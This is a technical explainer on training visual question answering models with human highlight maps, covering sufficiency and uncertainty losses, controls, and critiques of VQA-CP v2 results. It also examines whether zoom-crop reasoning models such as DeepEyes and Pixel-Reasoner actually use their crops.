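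The models' gradients did respond to the highlights. In UpDn, the rank correlation between gradient scores and human scores was 0.01. After HINT, it rose to 0.10 with human highlights and to between 0.05 and 0.06 with random ones, but fell just below zero with irrelevant ones. HINT made the gradients somewhat more human-like, but this brought no extra accuracy. With self-critical reasoning, the correlation was higher after training on irrelevant highlights (0.06) than on human ones (0.03).

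Shrestha and colleagues then looked only at correct answers and checked whether the box with the largest gradient score was among the three that the human annotations ranked highest. It was for 29.8% of the correct answers from HINT and 19.8% of those from self-critical reasoning. Both figures are higher than for any of the other versions, and higher than the roughly 8% expected from picking one of the 36 boxes at random. By this measure, though, most correct answers did not depend mainly on the evidence.

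### Forgetting the training answers

Shrestha and colleagues propose that the gain came from the extra loss used in fine-tuning, not from the highlights. In their explanation, the loss stops the model from fitting the training answers closely, so it loses part of its preference for answers that were frequent in training. This is consistent with the first column of the results, where accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% with both methods, whichever highlights were used.

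Losing that preference helps with yes/no questions on VQA-CP v2, because "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. On VQA v2, where the frequencies are similar in training and validation, the same change should lower accuracy, and validation accuracy did fall by 3 to 5 points.

Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain for HINT on VQA v2, which seems to contradict this. The difference comes from the questions used for fine-tuning. Shrestha and colleagues also saw small improvements when they fine-tuned on the whole VQA v2 training set, but accuracy fell steadily during fine-tuning when they used only the questions with highlights, as in the VQA-CP experiments.

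To test the explanation, they designed a loss that has nothing to do with images:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ BCE(P, 0)

P is the list of the model's scores for all candidate answers, and A is the list of correct targets. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each candidate as a separate prediction between 0 and 1. The first term is the ordinary answer loss. The second pushes the scores of all answers toward zero, including the correct one, so it penalises the model whether it is right or wrong. The weight λ is 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix. Accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 test was 48.9% when this loss was applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions and 48.2% when it was applied to all of them. These results are about the same as HINT's with human highlights.

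This experiment shows that human highlights are unnecessary for a gain of 8 or 9 points on VQA-CP v2. It is less clear how the forgetting happens. Suppose that among training questions the model cannot tell apart, a fraction q have the answer "no". The answer loss alone is lowest when the model gives "no" a score of q. With the second term, the lowest point is at

p = q / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a score of 0.7 for "no" becomes 0.35 and a score of 0.3 for "yes" becomes 0.15, so "no" still scores higher. A model that minimised this loss completely would give the same answer as before. The gain presumably depends on stopping training well before that point (Shrestha and colleagues report accuracy after eight epochs), or on limits to what the network can fit.

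Their argument from the fall in training accuracy is weaker than the rest, and much weaker than the evidence from the controls. They expect a model that really uses the visual evidence to improve on both training and test questions, so they treat the fall as a sign that neither method achieved this. But a model that had memorised answer frequencies would lose training accuracy when it stopped relying on them, even if it also learned to use the right boxes.

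### How VQA-CP rewards the opposite answer

Forgetting the answer frequencies learned in training improves a model's VQA-CP score unusually well. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that, for a given question opening, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in the training set. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan worked on both papers, so the two critiques are not independent, but the second is based on separate experiments.

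The simplest of these uses no image and no trained network. It counts how often each answer occurs in training for each question opening, inverts the counts, and draws an answer at random with those weights. If "no" occurred 70 times and "yes" 30 times, the weights are 1/70 and 1/30, and the method answers "yes" 70% of the time. Another trick takes an ordinary UpDn model and blocks its top-ranked answer, so that it always gives the second-ranked one. A third, the random-image loss, is closer to published methods. It pairs training questions with images from other questions and lowers the score of the original correct answer, because the new image offers no support for it.

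| Method | Held-out training questions | VQA-CP v2 test | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 37.6% | 10.4% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| UpDn, second choice | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% |
| UpDn, random-image loss (weight 12) | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

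The last three columns break down the test accuracy. Random guessing with inverted frequencies was more accurate on yes/no and number questions than any published method in the comparison. The random-image loss scored about 6 points higher overall than self-critical reasoning, but its accuracy on "other" questions was almost the same as UpDn's. Its accuracy on held-out training questions also fell by more than 10 points.

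One common habit that made the problem hard to see was tuning on the test set, since VQA-CP has no official validation set. Accuracy on yes/no and number questions depends heavily on the settings and on when training stops. A researcher who chooses these using the test set can therefore unintentionally select the amount of forgetting that gives the best test score.

The other habit was to check ordinary accuracy by training a second copy of the model on VQA v2. Because "yes" and "no" are about equally common there, inverting their frequencies barely lowers accuracy. Random guessing with inverted frequencies scored 64.1% on yes/no questions in VQA v2, compared with 65.6% for the ordinary frequencies. On held-out VQA-CP training questions, it scored 55.4%, compared with 70.1%. Testing the second copy therefore doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy the first copy, trained on VQA-CP, loses.

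Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend holding out 8,000 training questions so that the same trained model can be tested on both kinds of questions, and focusing on "other" questions. When they trained and tested only on "other" questions, the random-image loss raised test accuracy from 46.0% to at most 48.0% and lowered held-out accuracy by 2.3 points. Some of the improvement may be real, but it is far smaller than the gain in overall scores.

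Shrestha and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the random-highlight control. The questions with human attention maps happen to have answer frequencies closer to the test set's than those of the full training set. Fine-tuning on these questions could help for that reason alone, and every version of HINT would benefit equally, whatever its highlights. They did not fine-tune a model on the same questions with only the answer loss, which would have measured this effect. However, their zero-target loss does not need those questions, so forgetting is enough to produce a gain of the same size.

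### Choosing what the control destroys

Comparing human highlights with random ones is informative only if the comparison also includes a model trained without highlights, because random highlights can lower accuracy. When Ying and colleagues used random highlights with all of their objectives together, accuracy fell below the baseline. In such a case, the gap between human and random highlights overstates how much the human ones help.

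The way the control produces its wrong highlights also matters. Giving each box a random number destroys everything about a human map, including its typical size and its bias towards the centre. Moving whole maps to the wrong images keeps these general properties and destroys only the match between map and image. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) used this shuffled control on a vision transformer that classifies images, fine-tuning its attention on maps of where people look. Matched maps made the model's attention resemble human gaze more closely than shuffled ones did, but shuffled maps also had some effect. The model's extra attention to animate things, measured as a difference in attention density, was 0.021 before fine-tuning, 0.025 with shuffled maps and 0.029 with matched ones, so about half of the increase did not require the right map. Classification accuracy stayed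 level with the original model's, so here too more human-like attention did not improve the answers.

### Was the evidence among the boxes?

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object that human highlights may also have failed in the earlier tests because the models never received the evidence that the highlights marked. A detector may draw a box around bananas but produce features that describe lemons, or miss the bananas entirely. If highlights are converted to box scores by position alone, a box in the highlighted area still gets a high importance score, and the loss trains the model to rely on features that do not support the answer.

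In Reich and Schultz's GQA experiments, only 30% of the training questions had all the necessary evidence among the detected boxes. Matching by position marked an average of 5.4 boxes per question as relevant, but only 2.6 also had the right content, so more than half were irrelevant. To read and check the content, they replaced the detector's usual 2,048 numbers with word vectors for the object's name and attributes and the coordinates of its box.

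They corrected the test by separately scoring the questions whose evidence the detector had found completely, about a quarter of the total. For training, they kept the other questions and repaired the inputs, using GQA's annotations to correct misrecognised objects and add missing ones. They then marked as relevant only the boxes that matched in both position and content. They did not repair the test inputs.

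The table shows how much each method changed UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a model trained on the same inputs without highlights. Attention alignment is a cosine loss between attention weights and highlights, and VisFIS is the combined method of Ying and colleagues.

| Method | Usual training, all questions | Usual training, evidence present | Repaired training, all questions | Repaired training, evidence present |
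|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | +0.9 | +1.7 | +3.3 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.9 | −0.7 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.4 | −1.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| Self-critical reasoning | −0.3 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 |

Under the usual conditions, three of the four methods lowered accuracy on the full test. With repaired training inputs, all four raised it, and they helped more on questions whose evidence was present. Attention alignment, which earlier researchers had dismissed, did better than both gradient methods. Even without highlights, repairing the inputs raised accuracy on the questions with evidence from 55.9% to 62.5%, a slightly larger gain than VisFIS then added.

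One of Reich and Schultz's comparisons partly substitutes for a random-highlight control, which they did not run. They also trained on the repaired inputs with less accurate highlights, matched by position alone. On the questions with evidence, this reduced VisFIS's gain from 6.3 to 3.9 points and attention alignment's gain from 3.6 to 1.5, so the content of the highlights does seem to matter for these two methods. The gain from self-critical reasoning fell only from 1.8 to 1.4 points, so most of it could still be a general effect of the extra loss. The comparison is imperfect because matching by position gives graded scores, while matching by content gives only a maximum or a minimum.

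The results also depend on the model and the dataset. With LXMERT and repaired inputs, VisFIS added 2.8 points on the questions with evidence, self-critical reasoning added 0.1, and HINT lost 2.2. On VQA-HAT, which has human-made highlights, the methods gave no consistent benefit. The best gain on questions with evidence was 0.3 points, while individual runs differed from their average by around 2 points. The annotations available for repairing those images cover only 80 kinds of objects and no attributes, so VQA-HAT was a much poorer test of the idea. Reich and Schultz recommend using GQA.

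Their experiments answer part of the criticism. They show that a loss based on highlights can help when the inputs contain the evidence and the highlights mark it accurately, and that the poor results under ordinary conditions understate how much it can help. They do not show that human highlights caused the original gains on VQA-CP v2. HINT and self-critical reasoning, the two methods that Shrestha and colleagues examined, also benefited least from the better conditions.

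Higher accuracy on this GQA split is also limited evidence that a model uses the right objects. A follow-up paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), measured whether each answer depended on the relevant objects. UpDn answered 44.6% of the out-of-distribution questions correctly, but it answered only 14.9% correctly while properly relying on those objects. About two thirds of its correct answers therefore lacked proper reliance on them, even though the test was designed to make guessing from the question fail.

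## How is a model trained to answer from the highlighted region alone?

The alignment losses keep the image complete and change how the model's answer depends on it. A sufficiency objective instead hides everything outside the evidence region and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. Ying and colleagues define it as

L_Suff = CrossEnt(f(x_e), y)

Here e marks each box as important (1) or unimportant (0), and x_e is the input after the Replace function overwrites every unimportant box. The model f gives a probability to each possible answer, and y is the correct answer. CrossEnt is cross-entropy, here minus the natural logarithm of the probability f gives to y. The model also trains on the complete image with the ordinary answer loss.

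### One training step on four boxes

Suppose the detector draws four boxes on the image of the fruit stall, and the question is what color the bananas are. With the VQA-HAT threshold of 0.55, only the bananas count as important. The table shows three of each box's 2,048 numbers.

| Box | Human score | e | Original features | Features in x_e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8, 0.1, 1.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 1.2 |
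| Crate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Awning | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1, 0.0, 0.4 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Limes | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −1, −1, −1 |

The training step then runs as follows:

1. The model receives the complete image and gives "yellow" a probability of 0.80. The answer loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22.
2. The model receives x_e with the same question. It gives "yellow" 0.40, "green" 0.35 and all other answers 0.25. The sufficiency loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92.
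3. With a weight of 1 on each loss, the total is 1.14.
4. The software computes how the total changes with each weight in the network. For the masked input, the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's score is the model's probability minus the target, which is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60 for "yellow" and 0.35 for "green". The update therefore raises the score for "yellow" and lowers the score for "green".

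The overwritten boxes look the same in every image, so the model can use only the banana box and the words of the question to distinguish yellow bananas from green ones. If the question already makes "yellow" very likely, the loss is low from the start and the model learns little about bananas.

The loss also does not constrain which regions the model relies on when it sees the complete image. A model could use the banana box when the others are blank but rely on the awning whenever it is visible, and both losses would still be low. The same weights process both inputs, so some of what the model learns from masked images probably carries over to complete ones, but the loss does not guarantee it.

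Another limitation is that the model doesn't have to find the evidence when it sees only the highlighted region. With a complete image, it has to work out which box the question refers to before it can identify the color. On CLEVR-XAI, UpDn trained with this loss answered 76.9% of in-distribution questions correctly from the evidence region alone, but 71.9% from the complete image. For a counting question, the number of boxes left visible may even reveal the answer.

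### Two predecessors in image classification

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, applied the same idea to pixels. They kept the object in a photograph, replaced its background, and trained the classifier to give the original label:

Φ(x, r) = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x̂

Here r is 1 for the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, x̂ is the filler, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The fillers included random noise, shuffled background pixels, and small changes computed to mislead the classifier.

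They tested this on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. In its hardest test, each object appears on a background from the next class in the list. Training with shuffled backgrounds raised accuracy on this test from 47.5% to 53.3%, and on the original photographs from 82.0% to 83.5%. Random noise worked about as well, while the misleading changes hardly helped.

The classifier's reliance on backgrounds changed much less than its accuracy. Chang and colleagues replaced an image's background with one from the next class and measured how much the classifier's probability for that class rose. It rose by 10.1 percentage points with ordinary training and 9.2 after training with shuffled backgrounds. They infer that the method helps partly because the classifier gets better at recognising the objects. This supports the concern that a model can learn to use the evidence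 while still relying on shortcuts.

The gains also varied between datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show water birds on water and land birds on land. On test images with the opposite pairing, random-noise backgrounds raised accuracy from 76.1% to 80.7%. On wildlife photographs from camera locations not used in training, random or shuffled backgrounds improved the score by less than a point, within the variation between runs.

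Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, degraded the background instead of replacing it. They trained on

x* = x + z ⊙ (1 − c)

where c is a mask of the core region, meaning the parts that belong to the object, and z is Gaussian noise. The strength of the noise determines how much context the model can still use. Some context is useful, as when a bright flame hides the matchstick that produces it. For an image without a mask, setting c to 1 everywhere gives back ordinary training.

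To get enough masks, Singla and colleagues asked people to judge features of a neural network instead of marking every image. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five features of a trained network that best predicted the class. Crowd workers looked at examples of where each feature responded and decided whether the feature was part of the object. The workers classified 4,370 of the 5,000 features as core, meaning part of the object. The researchers then used maps of where these features respond as masks for more than a million images. This is much cheaper than drawing masks, but it can only mark parts that the network already detects.

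Networks trained with noise overfitted to it and became less accurate on clean images. Singla and colleagues therefore left the noise out of randomly chosen batches, for example half of them. They also tried penalizing the gradient outside the core region. The table gives averages over four runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

| Training | Clean images | Noise outside the core | Noise on the core |
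|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% |
| Noise outside the core | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% |

Training and testing used the same kind of noise, so a model could improve in the second column just by learning to tolerate noise. If that were the explanation, accuracy with noise on the core should also have risen, but it fell when both methods were used together. So the combination seems to have made the classifier depend more on the object. The evidence for noise alone is weaker, because its 7-point gain comes with a margin of 6.4 points.

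### Why the filler matters

A model trained only on complete images has never encountered a row of identical blank boxes. If it answers badly when most boxes are blank, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* for methods that explain a model by hiding parts of its input. They argue that altered inputs should resemble what the model saw in training. Ying and colleagues followed their guidelines by training on randomly masked images before comparing explanation methods. Training with the sufficiency objective also makes blank boxes familiar to the model.

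To choose a filler, Ying and colleagues trained UpDn with the alignment loss alone and with the alignment and sufficiency losses together, but not with the sufficiency loss alone. The table shows accuracy on CLEVR-XAI development questions.

| Filler for a hidden box | Alignment | Alignment and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| −1 in every position | 68.29% | 70.67% |
| Original features plus Gaussian noise | 68.80% | 69.94% |
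| A random box from the same batch | 67.54% | 69.25% |
| 0 in every position | 68.41% | 68.55% |
| The hidden boxes' numbers in shuffled order | 43.10% | 46.10% |

Ying and colleagues chose −1 because it had the highest average over the two columns, 69.48%, narrowly ahead of Gaussian noise at 69.37%. They don't explain why −1 worked better than 0 when they added the sufficiency loss. One possibility is that the detector's features are normally zero or positive, so a vector of −1s can't be mistaken for a real object.

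A random box from the batch is more realistic than a blank, but it adds its own content. If it shows limes, the model receives apparent evidence for "green" along with the bananas. Gaussian noise may leave some of the hidden box readable.

The very low scores for shuffling are weak evidence about the sufficiency loss, because accuracy was already 43.10% without that loss. The alignment loss in this experiment used leave-one-out scores, which also require a filler, so it probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. Ying and colleagues also tested an adaptation of Chang and colleagues' method that shuffles the hidden features but uses gradients as its explanation. It scored 70.8% on in-distribution CLEVR-XAI questions, compared with 71.4% for the baseline.

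Although shuffling worked on ImageNet-9, the same adaptation lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on VQA-HAT from 28.8% to 18.0%. A likely reason is that a pixel value measures brightness wherever it appears, so shuffled pixels just look like noise. But each position in a box vector has its own meaning, so shuffling may produce a vector that resembles an object with random properties. The adaptation of Singla and colleagues' method, which adds Gaussian noise to the hidden boxes, scored 29.3% on the same questions.

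### Random subsets as a control

Since training on any masked images makes blank boxes familiar, Ying and colleagues needed a control that masks images without using highlights. They trained UpDn on random subsets of boxes:

L_Suff-Random = E_s [CrossEnt(f(x_s), y)]

Here s is a random subset of boxes to keep, and E_s is the average over such subsets. In practice, the software draws one new subset each time an image comes up in training.

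| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | Answer loss only | With random subsets | With human subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 71.37% | 71.73% | 71.87% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 36.80% | 39.08% | 40.91% |
| Accuracy with only the evidence region visible | 48.82% | 73.59% | 76.94% |
| Average confidence with the evidence region hidden | 55.17% | 60.93% | 81.42% |
| Plausibility (rank correlation × 100) | 28.82 | 17.32 | 16.27 |

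Training on human-highlighted subsets raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 4.1 points, and training on random subsets raised it by 2.3, so a little over half of the gain did not require highlights. When only the evidence region was visible, random subsets produced about 25 of the 28 points gained. The untrained model therefore scored low on that test far more because it was unfamiliar with blank boxes than because it could not use the evidence.

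Random subsets did not help everywhere. On GQA, out-of-distribution accuracy was 31.7% with them and 31.8% without. For LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI, it was also 0.2 points lower with them. On VQA-HAT, it rose by 0.6 points, which is less than the margin of error. Ying and colleagues report results for the human version on its own only for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, so it is unclear whether its 1.8-point advantage would hold on photographs.

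The control also depends on drawing new random masks throughout training. In a model that combined all the objectives, Ying and colleagues gave the sufficiency loss a fixed random mask for each image instead of the human highlight. Out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 43.78% to 36.70%, about the same as with the answer loss alone. When masks are redrawn, bananas hidden by one mask may be visible in the next. If a fixed mask hides them, the model has to give the right answer every time without seeing them, which encourages it to memorise the image or rely on the question.

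Training on human subsets had a side effect, shown in the fourth row: when the evidence was hidden and only unimportant boxes remained, the model's average confidence in its answer was 81%, up from 55% before. This follows from the training data, in which every masked image contained the evidence, so the model could learn that whatever remains visible justifies a definite answer. Random subsets sometimes hide the evidence but keep the correct answer as the target. The model cannot always get these right, and cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, which probably explains why confidence rose only to 61% with random subsets.

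The drop in plausibility may have the same cause. Plausibility depends on the scores a model gives to boxes shown one at a time, so a model that treats any visible box as evidence will give high scores to boxes that people consider unimportant.

### When the model chooses the region itself

Some VLMs can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. The model writes some text, specifies a rectangle, receives the enlarged crop, and continues until it answers. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, actually use their crops.

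Liu and colleagues replaced each crop with a different part of the image and left the written reasoning unchanged. On V* Bench, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs, accuracy fell by 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, and neither drop was statistically significant. When they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning, accuracy fell by 13.1 and 8.2 points. They conclude that the models largely ignore the crops.

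The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When a crop is wrong, the models still have the original image, and their text may already describe what the correct crop showed, but an inserted mistake points them to a particular wrong answer. Still, the crops were also often poor. Given only the question and the crops, GPT-4o answered 59.4% of the V* Bench questions correctly with DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% with Pixel-Reasoner's.

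Liu and colleagues blame the rewards used in reinforcement learning, which encourage a model to zoom in regardless of what the crop shows. They trained a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, with a different reward:

r = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the required format. The sufficiency reward r_s is 1 if a larger VLM answers correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The minimality reward r_m favours small crops. The model produces eight responses to each question, and r_m is the average number of image tokens (the units in which a VLM reads an image) in each response's crops, divided by the number in the crops of the response being scored. The maximum value of r_m is 2, and α is 0.5.

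Suppose the crops average 250 tokens. A 200-token crop that shows the bananas earns an extra 0.5 · 1 · (250/200) = 0.63, while a 400-token crop that shows them earns 0.31. A 100-token crop that misses the bananas earns nothing extra, because r_s is 0.

Unlike the loss of Ying and colleagues, which teaches a model to answer from a region that people selected, this training needs no human highlights and teaches the model to select the region itself. Another model then answers from that region, so the reward is the same whether the model being trained uses its crop or answers from the original image.

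| V* Bench | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | Trained with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops sufficient, according to GPT-4o | 59.4% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| Crops sufficient, according to people | 56.5% | 43.7% | 71.7% |
| Crops support the model's answer, according to GPT-4o | 50.0% | 26.2% | 61.3% |
| Loss of accuracy with wrong crops | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

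The crops improved much more than the model's dependence on them did. V* Bench has 191 questions, so a loss of 3.7 points means seven fewer correct answers. That drop is statistically significant. The average drops on the two versions of HR-Bench, another high-resolution test, were only 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues tested only models of about this size.

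The paper's comparison of rewards supports its explanation for the poor crops. When the starting model was trained with only the accuracy and format rewards, its crops were sufficient to answer 28.8% of V* Bench questions. Adding a reward for using the zoom tool, with the same starting model, lowered this to 7.9%.

When trained with r_s but without r_m, the model cropped almost the entire image, usually twice per question. The crops' total area was 199% of the image, compared with 4% under the full reward. A region that covers everything is trivially sufficient. Human highlights have the same weakness, because if a highlight marks every box as important, x_e is identical to x and the sufficiency loss duplicates the answer loss.

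## How is a model trained to be unsure when the key evidence is missing?

Training UpDn to answer from the evidence region alone made it more confident when that region was hidden. An uncertainty objective trains the model on images without the evidence region and penalises it for preferring any answer. Ying and colleagues define it as

L_Unc = KL(Unif(|Y|), f(x_u))

Here u = 1 − e marks the unimportant boxes, so x_u is the input after the Replace function overwrites every important box. Unif(|Y|) gives the same probability to each of the |Y| answers in the model's list. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. With K answers and model probabilities p_1 to p_K, the loss is

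L_Unc = Σ_i (1/K) · ln((1/K) / p_i)

At the fruit stall, x_u hides the bananas and keeps the crate, the awning and the limes. Suppose the list contains only "yellow", "green", "brown" and "red", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Then

L_Unc = 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.7) + 3 · 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.1) = −0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43

The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms, and it is zero when the output is uniform. Its derivative with respect to an answer's score is the answer's probability minus 1/4, which is 0.45 for "yellow" and −0.15 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the score for "yellow" and raises the other three.

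The uniform distribution comes first in the loss, so the loss grows without limit as the probability of any answer approaches zero. The model therefore has to give every answer in the list a non-negligible probability, including answers that make no sense for the question. If the order were reversed, the loss could never exceed ln 4, or about 1.39.

### Unsure, or just different?

Earlier methods used another target for images without the evidence. Chang and colleagues removed the object from a photograph, filled the gap, and trained the classifier to predict any class except the true one:

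L_cf = −ln(1 − P(y))

P(y) is the probability the classifier gives to the original class. The table shows both losses applied to the four colors, with "yellow" as the correct answer.

| Probabilities for yellow, green, brown, red | Uncertainty loss | "Anything but yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 1.20 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
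| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the model gives "green" a probability close to 1 even though the bananas are hidden from it. This output is the worst under the uncertainty loss and nearly perfect under the other loss.

The "anything but" loss can also reverse the answer frequencies. Suppose that 70% of a group of yes/no questions have the answer "yes", and that the masked image gives no clue. If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average loss is

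−0.7 · ln(1 − p) − 0.3 · ln(p)

which is lowest at p = 0.3. The model does best by favouring "no", the rarer answer. VQA-CP happens to reward this habit.

Chang and colleagues also tried a target that was uniform over all classes and one that was uniform over all classes except the true one. They report, without giving figures, that the first removed spurious correlations poorly and that the "anything but" loss worked best. This may be because the "anything but" loss turns the background into evidence against its usual class, which offsets what the classifier learns from complete photographs. A uniform target only makes the background neutral when the object is absent.

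One of their results fits this explanation. When they filled the gap with tiles cut from the background, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 58.8% on objects placed on another background from their own class, but only from 47.5% to 45.9% on backgrounds from the next class in the list. The test images also contain tiled backgrounds, so the classifier had probably learned to treat a tiled background as evidence against that background's class.

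The best filler for the removed object was plausible scenery painted in by a generative network. Training with it raised accuracy on next-class backgrounds to 50.0% and lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 82.0% to 80.5%. After this training, switching to a next-class background raised the probability of that class by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.1 after ordinary training and 9.2 after training on intact objects with shuffled backgrounds. Training with the object removed therefore reduced reliance on the background more than training with it intact, although keeping the object gave higher accuracy. Chang and colleagues also noticed that a gap with the exact outline of a bird still reveals the bird, so they removed whole rectangles instead.

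*Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) used a similar target without human highlights. The method first keeps the objects whose names resemble nouns in the question and answer, then uses the gradient of the correct answer's probability to select the critical ones. The model answers the question from these critical objects alone. The method then deletes the model's highest-ranked answers from the list of correct answers and trains the model on the remaining objects, with whatever is left of the list as the target. If the question asks the color of a green tie, the new target amounts to "not green".

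If the model already answers correctly from the critical objects, the list ends up empty and the target is zero for every answer, as in the zero-target loss of Shrestha and colleagues. That loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 without hiding any objects, so a gain on that test is weak evidence that hiding the right objects matters.

The gains by question type support this doubt. Masking objects raised plain UpDn's accuracy from 39.7% to 41.0% on the VQA-CP v2 test. When the researchers combined UpDn during training with a second model that receives only the question, masking raised accuracy from 39.9% to 49.7%. Yes/no accuracy rose from 42.0% to 75.0%, but accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.3% to 45.5%.

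A later version of the method, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering*, replaces the deletion with a graded target:

t(a) = 1 − P⁺(a)

P⁺(a) is the model's probability for correct answer a when it sees only the critical objects. If the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 when it sees only the bananas, the target for "yellow" without them is 0.1. If the probability is only 0.2, the target is 0.8. This high target is sensible if the method selected the wrong objects, but if it selected the right ones and the model has not yet learned to use them, the target trains the model to say "yellow" from the crate and the awning.

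This version also hides any box that overlaps a critical box by at least 60%, using the same overlap measure as the GQA box scores. Otherwise, a second box around the same bananas would reveal the answer. Much larger boxes stay visible under this rule. For example, a box around the whole stall that is ten times the size of the bananas overlaps them by only 10%.

According to the survey *Visual Question Answering* (2023), the method in *Answer Questions with Right Image Regions* (Yibing Liu and colleagues, 2022) looks for key regions that receive little attention from the model and uses masks to increase that attention. Ying and colleagues group it with the method of Chang and colleagues because both encourage a different answer when the evidence is missing. The loss that Ying and colleagues use encourages an unsure answer instead.

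### How unsure should the model be?

A uniform distribution is a strange answer to a yes/no question because it puts almost all the probability on answers that cannot be right. With GQA's 1,878 possible answers, "yes" and "no" get about 0.05% each, and the other answers get 99.9% in total. The loss also penalizes a more sensible kind of uncertainty. If the answers in the four-answer example are "yes", "no", "yellow" and "tennis", a model might give 0.49 to "yes", 0.49 to "no" and 0.01 to each of the others. This model is as unsure as it reasonably can be, yet its loss is 1.27, three times the loss of the model that gave "yellow" 0.7.

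The alternative to a uniform target is calibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often it is right, so answers it gives with a probability of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. When the evidence is missing, its probabilities reflect how often each answer is correct given the question and whatever remains of the image. For the "Do you see a" questions in the original VQA dataset, a calibrated model that sees no image gives "yes" a probability of 0.87. The uniform target, technically called maximum entropy, spreads probability as evenly as possible. It matches the calibrated target only when every answer in the list is equally common.

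If 70% of hidden bananas are yellow and each of the other three colors accounts for 10%, the output that had an uncertainty loss of 0.43 nats at the start is perfectly calibrated, but the uncertainty loss trains the model away from it. The ordinary answer loss, applied to x_u with the true answers, would favor the calibrated output, because it averages 0.94 nats for that output and 1.39 for a uniform one.

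There is still a case for the uniform target. A model learns answer frequencies from its training data, and these may not hold elsewhere. On a split like VQA-CP, a model calibrated on the training data will often be confidently wrong when it lacks evidence. A uniform output is uninformative but never confidently wrong. The uniform target also directly discourages answering from the question alone, which is the habit that highlights are supposed to break.

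That argument applies to what a model infers from the question, but it is weaker for what the model infers from the rest of the image. Suppose the question is "What sport is this?" and the highlighted region is a player's racket. When the racket is hidden, the court is still visible, so "tennis" is a well-supported answer, but the uniform target penalises the model for favouring it.

A compromise would be a uniform distribution over the answers that fit the question, which for a yes/no question is 0.5 each. This would remove the absurd answers without teaching the model how often each answer occurs in the training data. Ying and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the distance from the target, including KL divergence and cosine similarity, but the target was always uniform over the whole list of answers.

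### Detecting the mask instead of the missing evidence

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on CLEVR-XAI with the answer loss and the uncertainty loss. The table compares this model with one trained on answers alone and with models that also used the sufficiency loss.

| UpDn on CLEVR-XAI | Answer loss only | With uncertainty | With sufficiency | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 71.37% | 71.30% | 71.87% | 72.33% |
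| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 36.80% | 38.34% | 40.91% | 41.54% |
| Average confidence with the evidence region hidden | 55.17% | 4.16% | 81.42% | 41.68% |
| Accuracy with only the evidence region visible | 48.82% | 10.75% | 76.94% | 77.83% |
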